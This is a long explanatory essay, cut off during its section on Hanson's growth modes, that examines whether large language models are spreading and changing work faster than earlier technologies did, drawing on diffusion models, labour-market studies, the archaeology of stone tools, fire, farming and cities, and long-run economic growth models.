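# Why large language models are expected to pose new societal challenges: the speed of transition compared with earlier technological change

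## What does it mean to say that this transition is unusually fast?

Many writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect large language models to strain societies more than earlier technologies did, because the change is coming faster. These models are computer systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Current models also write code and use other software to carry out tasks.

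Language models are older than the public debate about them. Before most people had heard of them, a University of Michigan project had already predicted that policymakers, patients, scientists and others would use them widely. OpenAI released an early model, GPT-2, in February 2019. Access changed in November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which let anyone with a phone or a computer ask a language model questions for free.

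Several prominent people have argued that this transition is unusually fast. Max Roser, founder of the online publication Our World in Data, wrote in *Technology over the long run* (2023) that people now live through "extraordinarily fast technological change", and that AI might compress decades of it into a year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI is progressing much faster than earlier technological revolutions, so workers face an unusually painful transition in the short term. In *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026), Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates contrasts AI with the American move from farm work to office work, which took several generations.

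The three men measure different kinds of speed, and a technology can be fast in one and slow in another. Roser looks at the gap between one major invention and the next. Amodei looks at what the models can do, and writes that within two years they went from struggling with a single line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers. Gates looks at how long a population took to change occupations.

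### Five measures of speed

It helps to separate five quantities that the word "speed" can refer to:

- Capability: how fast the technology itself improves.
- Adoption: how fast people or firms take it up. Surveys usually report the share who have used it within some period.
- Intensity: how much they use it once they have it, for instance in hours per week.
- Effects: how soon it changes work and output, as wages, employment and productivity record them.
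- Response: how soon laws and institutions adjust.

A transition here means the whole period from a technology's first working form to its settled effects on how people live and work. Adoption figures alone cannot measure its length. The transition to language models has not ended, so any figure for its full length is a forecast. Bill Gates puts it at about 20 years, according to El Cronista's *Bill Gates, Microsoft cofounder*, which reports on an interview he gave in October 2026.

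Electricity could be said to have taken 14 years or about 40, depending on the measure. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, date its breakthrough to 1879–82, when Thomas Edison produced his lamp and opened the Pearl Street power station in New York. They date the first usable product to 1896, when a transmission line began carrying power from Niagara Falls, 14 years after Pearl Street opened. Eight years after the Niagara line, electric motors supplied only a tenth of the power in factories. Electric service reached about two-fifths of American households some 26 years after Niagara, or roughly 40 years after Pearl Street. Farm households got electricity over 30 years later than cities, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). Measurable gains in productivity also took decades. Society's response has no single date because it consists of many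 separate laws, standards and customs.

### How technologies spread

Economists class steam power, electricity and computers as general-purpose technologies. In the standard description, given by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg in 1995, such a technology has uses in most parts of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the industries that use it. Esposito and Zhang place AI in this class. They cite an estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80 percent of American workers, though this estimate covers possible uses and doesn't predict how soon they will be adopted. Being a general-purpose technology makes a large effect more likely, but it may also slow that effect, because such technologies have needed complementary investment (new skills, equipment and ways of organising work) before they produced their benefits,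 and that investment takes time.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population or an economy. It usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then flat as the remaining non-users become few or hard to persuade. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

share of users at time *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *m* is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling, and *r* sets the steepness. The share takes about 4.4/*r* years to climb from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling, or ten years if *r* is 0.44 per year.

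Early on, while users are few, growth is almost exponential, which means that the number of users doubles at regular intervals. This interval, the doubling time, is about 0.69/*r* years on the logistic curve, or 19 months in the example just given. A quantity that doubles every twelve months grows fourfold in two years, and one that doubles every six months grows sixteenfold. A share of the population cannot keep doubling, however, and it is hard to tell from the early part of the curve where the ceiling lies. Some measures of capability also have a ceiling, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, which cannot exceed 100. The length of the tasks that a model can complete has no fixed upper limit, so a doubling time can describe its growth for longer.

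The steepness of the curve is also different from the adoption lag, the years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country or group. A long lag shifts the whole curve later without making it flatter. American farms had a long lag for electricity, whether farmers signed up quickly or slowly once the lines arrived.

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of students at an elite college, cites research showing that newer technologies spread faster than older ones. It found that 80 percent of the students had adopted AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, and treats this as a departure from the usual S-curve of adoption. That reading seems too strong, because a steep enough S-curve would also pass 80 percent in two years. More usefully, the study explains the speed by pointing out that students needed no new equipment and paid nothing. On this account,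 language models spread quickly partly because societies had already spent decades building the internet and buying devices.

### The argument, premise by premise

With the measures apart, the case for unusual strain comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier transitions left people and institutions time to adapt.
2. Language models are moving faster, on the same measure.
3. Effects on work and output follow adoption closely.
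4. People and institutions can adapt only at a limited rate.
5. So the strain will be greater than it was in earlier transitions.

Proponents defend the historical premise, that earlier transitions were slow enough for people to adapt, less than any other part of the argument, perhaps because it sounds obvious. But there are signs that some transitions that were slow by today's standards were still too fast for the people living through them. The Luddites were smashing stocking frames in 1811, and Esposito and Zhang, drawing on the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, warn that adjustment can take a generation and that its costs can destabilise politics. If that is the usual pattern, a slow transition offers less protection than the argument assumes. Gates's example of farm and office work could still be a case where the change was gradual enough for most families.

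To refute the claim that language models are spreading faster than earlier technologies, a critic would have to show that an earlier technology spread just as fast when measured from the same stage and among the same kind of people. Existing findings differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that AI has spread faster in the United States than the internet or the personal computer. Esposito and Zhang, who use a different starting date, describe its spread at work as fast but not unprecedented.

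The most disputed step is whether effects closely follow adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls this the "diffusion crux". Those who expect rapid effects argue that highly capable systems, unlike steam engines, could speed up their own integration into firms. Amodei adds that where established companies are slow, start-ups will help them adopt the technology or take their customers, so in his view slow diffusion only delays the effects. Those who expect slower effects point to the decades that earlier general-purpose technologies needed, even those that eventually proved transformative.

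Several years of wide and heavy use with no change in output, wages or employment would be evidence against close-following effects, but a lack of change in the statistics is ambiguous at first. It fits slow integration, and it also fits the early part of a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity stagnates or dips while firms invest in reorganising and rises only later. Esposito and Zhang, for example, find no difference up to the first quarter of 2026 in job gains and losses between industries more and less exposed to language models. Their economic model predicts this result if the gains spread over about seven years, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. They suggest looking for effects first within occupations and in the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs, before industry totals move.

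The premise of limited adaptation would be in doubt if schools, employers and legislatures adjusted more quickly when the technology moved more quickly. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes a test of this kind. AI continues the familiar pattern of technological change if labour markets, education systems and law adapt within years, but a break with that pattern becomes more likely if change overwhelms them within months. The test is not yet precise enough to apply, because it doesn't define adaptation or specify what to conclude when one institution copes and another does not. In Makrehchi's fairly reassuring reading of history, societies eventually absorbed each shock, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, into new institutions, though this allows for a good deal of hardship first.

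Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion depends on speed doing harm apart from the size of the change. A simulation by Esposito and Zhang gives some support for this. In it, AI becomes 50 percent more efficient in its use of computing power, in an economy where existing products need time to find more buyers. Hours of paid work fall by 4.6 percent if the whole gain arrives at once, but by at most 0.23 percent if it is spread over seven years. By year 15, hours in both cases are 0.32 percent above the level without the improvement. These numbers depend on assumed values for how people and firms behave, so they illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. The mechanism is consistent with Amodei's concession that speed alone does not prevent labour markets from eventually recovering.

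Historical evidence could still weaken the conclusion if it showed that hardship in past transitions depended mainly on the scale of the change or on public policy, and little on pace. Gates also holds that AI can substitute for human thinking, whereas the move out of farming created new jobs that required it. This worry would remain even if the transition were slow or its speed made little difference.

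### Two traps in the comparison

How much faster AI has spread than computers did depends on the starting date. Esposito and Zhang report that 46 percent of employed Americans used a computer at work in 1993, and that 45 percent used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026. Computers took 22 years to reach this level and AI about thirteen and a half if we count from the technical breakthroughs, the microprocessor of 1971 and the image-recognition system AlexNet of 2012. The figures are 16 years and about seven if we count from the first usable products, the home computers of 1977 and GPT-2 in 2019. They are 12 years and three and a half if we count from the products that set the mass standard, the IBM PC of 1981 and ChatGPT. AI was thus about 1.6 times as fast by the first count and more than three times as fast by the last.

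Whether AI spread faster than the internet depends on the starting date. Use of the internet at work reached 42 percent in 2001, six years after its commercial opening. AI took slightly longer to reach a comparable level if the count starts with GPT-2, and much less time if it starts with ChatGPT. Both dates are defensible but open to challenge, because GPT-2 was hardly a consumer product as the home computers of 1977 were, and a count from ChatGPT leaves out years in which the technology already worked. A fair comparison starts both technologies at the same stage and then checks whether another reasonable choice reverses the result.

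The other mistake is to compare the adoption of one technology with the effects of another. When people say electricity took decades, they often mean its effect on productivity, but when they say AI took two or three years, they mean people using a chatbot. Gates comes close to this mistake in his essay when he compares a technology that people can adopt quickly with a change in occupations that lasted generations. His case is sounder where he compares effects with effects, although he is then comparing a historical record with a prediction. According to Hindustan Times' *Three Takeaways From Bill Gates's 5,784-Word Warning on AI*, he expects AI to affect fields as different as factory production, programming, legal work and customer support within about ten years.

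Comparing mismatched populations also distorts the result. The study of students at an elite college compares their use of AI with the decades electricity took to become widespread, but a small, young and well-equipped group would probably have adopted almost anything early. Sceptics can make the same kind of mistake by comparing the spread of electric lighting with AI's absence from the productivity statistics. This makes AI look slow, but only because it compares one technology's adoption with another's economic effects.

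## How long did stone tools, farming and cities take to change human life?

Comparisons between AI and the whole of human history usually begin with stone tools. The earliest possible evidence of them is two fossil bones from Dikika in Ethiopia, probably an antelope's leg bone and a buffalo's rib, that are at least 3.39 million years old. The researchers who found them thought the marks on the bones came from cutting off flesh and striking the bones to reach the marrow. EARTH Magazine's *Butchery or trampling?* describes the dispute over the 12 marks, which a 2011 rebuttal attributed to animals trampling the bones in abrasive sediment.

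The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site in Kenya. *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya* (Harmand, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) describes stones that their makers both flaked and used for battering. These tools are about 700,000 years older than the oldest previously known. Researchers still debate the age and context of both Lomekwi 3 and the site that held the earlier record, according to *Parsimony, homology and the continuity of stone tool use*.

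Toolmaking probably began earlier still. Sonia Harmand, who led the Lomekwi work, told Science News (*Earliest known stone tools unearthed in Kenya*) that she expects tools at least 4 million years old to be found, because the Lomekwi makers already knew too much to be the first. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) extrapolates from the ages of known sites to estimate that deliberate stone flaking began about 3.89 million years ago, nearly 600,000 years before Lomekwi.

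### The Oldowan and the hand axe

Archaeologists sort early stone tools into traditions. In the Oldowan, which Key dates from about 2.9 million years ago, toolmakers held a stone core in one hand and knocked sharp flakes off it. In the Acheulean, which appeared in Africa about 1.76 million years ago, they flaked the core on both faces to make a hand axe, a large oval or pear-shaped cutting tool.

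Both traditions lasted a very long time. *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues, 2025) describes Oldowan tools from three layers at Namorotukunan in Kenya, the oldest from 2.75 million years ago and the youngest from 2.44 million. The climate became drier and less stable over that period, yet the toolmakers kept selecting particular kinds of rock and working them in much the same way. At 25 years to a generation, the site spans about 12,000 generations. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* finds no sign of step-by-step improvement across the Oldowan as a whole for well over a million years.

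The hand axe changed even less. *The Acheulean handaxe* describes limited variation in the tool's main features over roughly 1.5 million years, on two continents and in almost every habitat where early humans lived. That is about 60,000 generations, compared with a little over 200 between the first cities and today.

Other technologies changed while the hand axe stayed the same. Key lists bone tools by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points by 800,000 years ago, and wooden structures, digging sticks and spears by at least 400,000 years ago. Toolmaking also grew more elaborate, though late. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, compared how many steps toolmakers used in different periods. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), toolmaking took 1 to 6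 steps until about 1.8 million years ago, 4 to 7 until about 600,000 years ago, and 5 to 18 after that.

The researchers compared these counts with a baseline for toolmaking without cumulative culture, the process in which each generation improves on what it learned from the last. The earliest tools fall within the baseline, and only the later ones clearly exceed it. If this reading is right, technical knowledge built up on a large scale only in the last fifth of the stone tool record.

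### Why was change so slow?

One explanation for the slow change in stone tools is that the toolmakers could not invent new things. Another is that they copied their elders so faithfully that nothing new caught on. Premo and Kuhn (2010), in *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity*, find both explanations unsatisfactory. Both depend on mental traits that nobody can now observe, and neither fits well with the fact that these people learned to work very different kinds of stone and, after about 800,000 years ago, to live in the cooler north.

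Another family points to numbers. Joseph Henrich built an influential model of this kind to explain why the people of Tasmania lost some of their technology in the millennia after the last ice age. In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most learners fall short, but by luck or experiment a few do better. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is then

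−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of learners, *α* measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and *β* measures how widely the copies vary. When the result is negative, the group's skill declines. Because the formula uses the logarithm of *N*, doubling the group adds only about 0.69*β* to the result, so harder skills need much larger groups. A group needs about 620 learners to hold its level if *α* is seven times *β*, and about 1,670 if it is eight times *β*.

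*Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (Vaesen, 2012) tested this model under more cautious assumptions about how skill varies and how carefully learners choose whom to copy. Henrich's result largely held, but the result of a later simulation did not. Powell and colleagues had adapted that simulation from Henrich's model to explain the appearance of modern human behaviour. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* notes that in many other models, too, growing populations help knowledge accumulate and shrinking ones can lose it. But complexity means different things in these models. In some it is the number of parts in a cultural trait, while in others it is how inaccurately people copy the trait or how much it helps them survive.

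Premo and Kuhn suggest that the frequent extinction of local groups could also have slowed cultural change. They simulated 100 groups of up to 25 people. In each generation some groups died out by chance, and half of a neighbouring group moved into the empty place. The young copied the adults of their own group, and new traits arose only from occasional copying mistakes. The more often groups died out, the less the culture changed over time, and in some runs the outcome looked just like strict conformity. The total population stayed constant, so the slowdown did not come from having fewer people. Because the simulated traits gave no advantage to anyone who had them, the model fits small variations in how people worked stone better than it fits a new tool that helped its users survive.

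Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how much knowledge early toolmakers could have lost. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, they looked for gaps in the dates of African Oldowan sites that were too long to be chance. The longest gap was about 180,000 years, or 7,200 generations, which was not exceptional given the spacing of the sites around it. They infer that toolmaking continued in Africa from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago. Many local groups could still have lost the skill. Gaps this long could also hide cases in which people forgot how to make flakes and later reinvented the technique, which the researchers do not rule out.

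People may not have passed on the hand axe mainly by teaching and imitation. *The acheulean handaxe* notes that archaeologists have assumed they did since the early nineteenth century without testing it, and suggests that the behaviour was possibly partly inborn, as birdsong is. Bodies were certainly changing too. Key counts up to 15 hominin species (hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) that overlapped in time with the Oldowan. He connects toolmaking with stronger, better-braced hands and with smaller teeth, since people who cut up their food need to chew less. Stone Age change was therefore probably slow in part because biological evolution is slow, and the pace of evolution tells us little about how quickly a school or a parliament can adjust.

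### Fire

The control of fire, often the second milestone on long timelines, developed in stages. People could use fires started by lightning long before they could keep one going, and they learned to light their own long after that. *The discovery of fire by humans* describes the process as long and convoluted.

The earliest dates for fire use are still changing. Until recently, the firmest early evidence came from a layer about 1 million years old in Wonderwerk Cave, South Africa. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on small animal bones from an older layer, between 1.79 and 1.07 million years old. Burnt bone glows under blue light when seen through a suitable filter. All 32 of the white and grey bones from this layer glowed, and infrared analysis confirmed that each had been burnt. Wildfire is an unlikely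 cause so deep inside a cave, so the researchers conclude that hominins repeatedly carried fire in, but they do not claim that these hominins could make it. They cite a site in Israel, about 800,000 years old, as evidence of controlled fire, with repeated burning in the same spots.

The earliest known evidence of fire-making comes much later, from Barnham in Suffolk, England, where archaeologists found hearths with heated sediment and cracked flint axes from about 415,000 years ago. They also found two small pieces of pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck with flint. Pyrite is rare in the area, so someone had probably brought it there to light fires. The previous record came from Neanderthal sites 50,000 years old, according to Nature Asia's *Early evidence for deliberate fire-making* (2025). By these dates, the first fires at Wonderwerk came 26,000 to 55,000 generations before the first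 known fire-making.

Fire gave people warmth, protection from predators and food that was easier to digest. It also let them stay active after dark. In *Earliest fire-making dating back 400,000 years unearthed in Suffolk, England*, Davis reports the suggestion that hearths became places for teaching. The heaps of waste flint around the Barnham fires are consistent with this but don't prove it.

### Farming

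People took up farming independently in several parts of the world, starting about 11,500 years ago. They grew wheat and barley in the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East, rice and millet in China, and squash and later maize in Mexico. Farming later began separately in the Andes, New Guinea and eastern North America.

Domestication was slow even where it started early. Wild wheat and barley scatter their ripe grain, while domesticated forms keep it until they are threshed. In plant remains from Middle Eastern sites, the share of domesticated forms rises over about 2,000 to 3,000 years, or 80 to 120 human generations. Experiments with wild wheat had suggested that the right harvesting method could complete the change in 20 to 200 years. It apparently took longer because early growers did not use that method consistently and kept gathering wild plants alongside their crops.

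Radiocarbon dates show that farming spread across Europe from the south-east at an average of about one kilometre a year, or 25 kilometres in a generation. It took nearly 3,000 years to get from Greece to Britain. The pace was uneven, with long halts and sudden advances, and ancient DNA shows that farmers themselves moved into much of the continent. For a group of foragers in their path, the arrival of farming may have taken a few decades, so the change could have been abrupt for them even though it was gradual across Europe as a whole.

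Farming was not clearly good for early farmers. It fed more people from the same land, but in many regions their skeletons show more tooth decay and signs of poor nutrition and infection than those of foragers, and early European farmers were shorter than expected from their genes. The evidence varies from place to place, and only some kinds of ill health leave marks on a skeleton. Biological adaptation took far longer than the change in diet. Key gives the example of West African farmers who cleared forest for their crops, which led to more mosquitoes and therefore more malaria. Natural selection then favoured the sickle-cell gene, which protects against malaria but causes a serious blood disease in children who inherit it from both parents.

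### Cities

The first cities grew up in Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq, some 6,000 years after farming began nearby. Uruk, the best known, had tens of thousands of inhabitants by about 3300 BC, and its administrators left some of the earliest known writing. Louise Pryke (2023), a historian of the ancient world, explains in *ChatGPT is confronting, but humans have always adapted to new technology* that cuneiform, the Mesopotamian script, seems to have begun as a way to record economic data such as debts. People only later used it for diplomacy, omens and literature. The oldest surviving literary texts date from around 2600 BC, about 28 generations after the first tablets. We can therefore measure the time between writing's first use and a very different later one, which is possible for few other ancient technologies.

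Most people lived outside cities for almost all of the next 5,000 years. Rough estimates put the urban share of the world's population at less than a tenth in 1800 and about a sixth in 1900. By United Nations figures, it was 30 percent in 1950 and passed half in 2007. Those figures rely on each country's own definition of urban. When the United Nations applied a common standard in 2025, it counted 45 percent of people in cities and a further 36 percent in towns, so the date of the urban majority depends on whether towns count as urban. Either way, most of the growth in the urban share came in the last two centuries.

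England urbanised early and fast. About a third of its people lived in towns in 1801, just over half in 1851 and more than three-quarters in 1901. Someone born in 1801 could have seen the country change from mostly rural to mostly urban by the age of 50, in the same decades when factory work arrived.

Many of the new townspeople died young. William Farr, the statistician who compiled England's death records, calculated from the 1841 figures that life expectancy at birth was about 45 years in rural Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. Deaths in infancy and childhood accounted for much of the difference. Families crowded into houses without drains, and sewage got into the drinking water.

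Sanitation took decades to follow. Cholera first reached England in 1831, and Parliament passed the first national Public Health Act in 1848. London began building its main sewers in 1859, the year after the stench of the Thames disrupted Parliament. In 1875, 44 years after the first cholera outbreak, another act required all local authorities to provide drainage and clean water.

Of the transitions in this section, English urbanisation best supports the claim that institutions can adapt only at a limited rate, but speed was only part of the problem. London buried more people than it baptised for much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when it was growing more slowly, so crowding was deadly even without a sudden influx of people. Local politics also delayed improvements, because property owners often voted against paying for sewers. A faster response was possible in principle, and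 some towns acted well before others.

### From stone tools to ChatGPT

Max Roser's timeline for Our World in Data shows these changes in a single drawing. It begins as a spiral, with the first stone tools, 3.4 million years ago, at the centre and each turn representing 200,000 years. The control of fire comes twelve turns later. Roser had to unroll the spiral to fit in the last 12,000 years, and he stretched the line again from 1800 onwards because so many inventions date from that period. On an ordinary straight scale, nearly the whole drawing would be blank, and everything of interest would be squeezed into one corner.

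Roser predicts that AI could compress decades of change into a year, because intelligence drives innovation and machines that supply more intelligence could speed up every other kind of invention. This argument depends on what AI will be able to do, not on the shape of the spiral. Roser also sees technology becoming more powerful over time, and so thinks the question of who controls it should not be left to technologists.

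Pryke draws a more comforting lesson from a shorter stretch of the past. Her article, which the University of Sydney published three months after the launch of ChatGPT, argues that the people of Mesopotamia had already lived through similar upheavals. Their epics are full of new technology. Gilgamesh uses diving weights and a sail on his travels, and another king, Enmerkar, defeats a rival by inventing writing on clay. *Gilgamesh* describes city walls and other benefits of urban life, but also ruined landscapes and a lost closeness to the wild, and mostly heroes and kings benefit from the new tools. Pryke sees a similarity to present fears that AI will widen inequality and be used in cyberwarfare.

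The parallel shows that unease about technology is old, but not that earlier societies adapted at a comparable speed, because a single king in an epic can accomplish what took a society centuries. Pryke also credits the Mesopotamians with inventing agriculture, but farming began thousands of years before the cities and texts she describes.

In *How Stone Tools, Fire, and Language Paved the Highway to Artificial Intelligence*, the archaeologist Deborah Barsky argues that achievements have accumulated exponentially since the later Acheulean, and she extends this trend to a possible merging of human and machine intelligence. She doesn't measure the growth, so her account illustrates the comparison between AI and earlier technologies but does little to test it.

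### Does the comparison hold?

Most of the figures in such comparisons measure the time between inventions, not how long people took to adapt to them. The internet and ChatGPT are about 30 years apart, but that is not evidence of how long language models will take to change working life. The table lists the two kinds of interval separately and counts a generation as 25 years.

| Interval | Years | Generations | Kind of interval |
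|---|---|---|---|
| First known stone tools to first hand axes | 1.5 million | 62,000 | Gap between inventions |
| First fire at Wonderwerk to first known fire-making | 655,000 to 1.4 million | 26,000 to 55,000 | Gap between finds |
| Domestication of wheat and barley | 2,000 to 3,000 | 80 to 120 | Length of a change |
| Farming from Greece to Britain | nearly 3,000 | nearly 120 | Length of a spread |
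| First writing to first literature | 700 | 28 | Delay before a new use |
| England from a third to half urban | 50 | 2 | Part of a transition |

The longest intervals, which make the comparison striking, are all gaps between changes. They are not a measure of how hard it was to adapt, because a person who made the same tools as their great-grandparents had no new technology to adapt to. The periods in which people's way of life changed were far shorter, and the shortest ended while some people who remembered its start were still alive.

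The archaeological record is also less complete for earlier periods. Stone survives where other materials rot, and *Nut Cracking Tools Used by Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* notes that the organic tools that probably preceded stone ones are invisible to archaeologists. *Neandertal fire-making technology inferred from microwear analysis* explains that pyrite breaks down in humid air, so most early fire-lighting kits have probably vanished. Old fires can leave no visible trace. In *Hidden signatures of early fire at Evron Quarry (1.0 to 0.8 Mya)*, Stepka, Azuri and colleagues (2022) used chemical analysis to detect burning at a site in Israel where nobody had seen signs of it.

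Losses like these make the distant past look emptier than it was and exaggerate the acceleration. Even a single find can change the timeline. If the fire at Wonderwerk burned near the earliest date in its new range, Roser's twelve turns between tools and fire shrink to eight. But missing evidence is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration. Even a hundred unknown inventions, spread evenly over 2 million years, would be 20,000 years, or 800 generations, apart.

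Hindsight is a more serious problem. People who list milestones already know which inventions mattered, and they know the recent ones best. Roser's history of communication has separate entries for the telegraph, the telephone, the radio, the internet and the smartphone, while agriculture, which involved dozens of crops and animals on several continents, is one entry. Dividing recent history more finely than ancient history would make change appear to accelerate even if its pace had never changed. The dates can also mislead. Archaeologists usually date the first wheeled vehicles and the first writing to within a few centuries of each other, but Roser writes that several thousand years separate agriculture, writing and the wheel.

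In an early count discussed in *Complexity and technological evolution*, a researcher named Lehman plotted the "outstanding contributions" in eleven academic fields and found that they multiplied from the scientific revolution onwards. According to the article, such a count does not show that technology became more complex. It also depends on what later scholars considered outstanding. A better test would choose one measure in advance and apply it to every period. Paige and Perreault's count of toolmaking steps comes closer to this and still shows a rise after 600,000 years ago, so the acceleration is not simply a product of selective lists. However, their count covers only stone tools and can't be applied to software.

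Roser also argues, without relying on milestones, that for most of the past the technologies people knew as children were still central to their lives in old age, whereas recent generations have seen things become common that they could not have imagined when young. Oldowan tools and hand axes changed little over long periods, which supports his claim about the past. The rapid change he describes in recent generations began well before language models. His example is the 66 years between the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903 and the first Moon landing, both of which many people lived to see.

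## Has each great change come faster than the last?

Several researchers have tried to avoid the problem of choosing milestones by tracking a single quantity from prehistory to the present. Most use world population or gross world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. The two rose together for most of history. Nearly everyone lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so better techniques raised the population rather than living standards.

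These researchers agree that economic growth is far faster now than in the distant past, but they disagree about how it sped up. Some describe a continuous acceleration. Others describe a few growth modes, which are long periods when the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate, and say that growth jumps to a faster rate when one mode gives way to the next.

### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an influential explanation of continuous acceleration, based on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. A plough needs to be invented only once, whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

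Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's view that technology limits population. In his simplest model, output is *A* × *p*^*α*, where *A* is the level of technology and *p* is the number of people. Because land is fixed, *α* is less than one, and each extra worker adds less than the one before. Population grows when output per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below, so it settles where the two are equal. Better technology raises that size. A 1 percent improvement in technology lets population grow by 1/(1 − *α*) percent, or 3 percent if *α* is two-thirds. Technology, in turn, improves at the rate *g* × *p*, where *g* is the average person's contribution. Together these give

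growth rate of population = *g* × *p* / (1 − *α*)

The growth rate therefore rises in proportion to population. This relation would not hold if technology improved independently of population.

Kremer tested this with population estimates for 38 dates, from about 125,000 people in one million BC to 5.3 billion in 1990. Annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. When he gave longer periods more weight, that share fell to 62 percent, but the size of the effect hardly changed. Growth also sped up before the industrial era. It averaged less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and 0.073 percent between AD 1 and 1600. At those rates, population would double in about 95,000, 1,900 and 950 years.

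Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact with one another. Rising seas after the last ice age separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had nearly 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03, and Kremer ranks their technology in the same order, followed by Tasmania's. The people of Flinders Island had died out. He puts the probability of the four inhabited regions falling in this order by chance at 1 in 24.

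That is a very small sample, and the regions differed in more than size, such as in the plants and animals that people could domesticate. The model also predicts the ranking of the regions better than their population densities. To match the Old World's density, Kremer had to assume that population affected growth about six times as strongly as in his world data, and even then the model predicted only 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas.

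### Why hyperbolic growth reaches infinity

Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, but in Kremer's equation the doubling time shrinks as population grows, which makes the growth hyperbolic. By his estimate, a population of 1 billion doubles in about 95 years, the next doubling takes 48 years, and the one after that takes 24. If each doubling keeps taking half as long as the last, the total time never exceeds 191 years, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date.

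World population roughly followed this pattern for a while. It grew from 1 to 2 billion in a little over a century and from 2 to 4 billion in about 44 years, but the next doubling, to 8 billion, took about 48 years instead of 24. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and announced, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

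David Roodman, a researcher who has modelled long-run growth, gives a more general rule in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a critique of such models:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is population or output, *s* is a constant, and *B* measures how strongly growth responds to size. When *B* is zero, growth is exponential. When *B* is one, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Kremer's model. If *B* is positive, *y* reaches infinity at a finite date, because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor and so add up to a finite total. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55 for gross world product since 10,000 BC, so each doubling takes 68 percent as long as the one before.

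Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted this kind of curve to gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. His series begins at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, calculated by multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400, and ends at $73.6 trillion. He added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky run of inventions could alter later growth, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one simulation growth exploded by 3000 BC, while in others it had not done so by AD 5000. Simulations starting from actual output in 2019 gave a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

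That range covers chance and imprecise estimates, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong. The date also depends on which period is extrapolated. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, extrapolating growth from about AD 1 to 500 gives infinity between 1700 and 2000, and extrapolating from 500 to 1000 gives it at about 2100. Growth from 1300 to 1950 gives it in the late twentieth century, when it did not happen.

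Ordinary economic assumptions can produce a curve like Roodman's if investment also improves technology. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can then invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 units to 6 and output ninefold, to 36. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this explosive growth by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate that investment does not affect. Roodman finds that assumption implausible, since richer societies spend more on research.

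He does not expect infinite output. He treats the infinity as a sign that the equation stops working at some point, because something it leaves out has become important. In the equation, for example, every innovation spreads around the world instantly, whereas real innovations take time to adopt. Such delays rule out infinite output but still allow very fast growth. The equation also leaves out natural resources. When he added them to a simulation, output grew explosively until it used them up, then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is unstable over the long run, and that output might soar, plunge or do some of both. If an explosion does come, he thinks AI is its most plausible cause.

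### A sequence of growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a series of periods, or modes, of steady exponential growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. He supposes that the mode changes when a small, fast-growing sector keeps growing at the same rate until it makes up most of the economy. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

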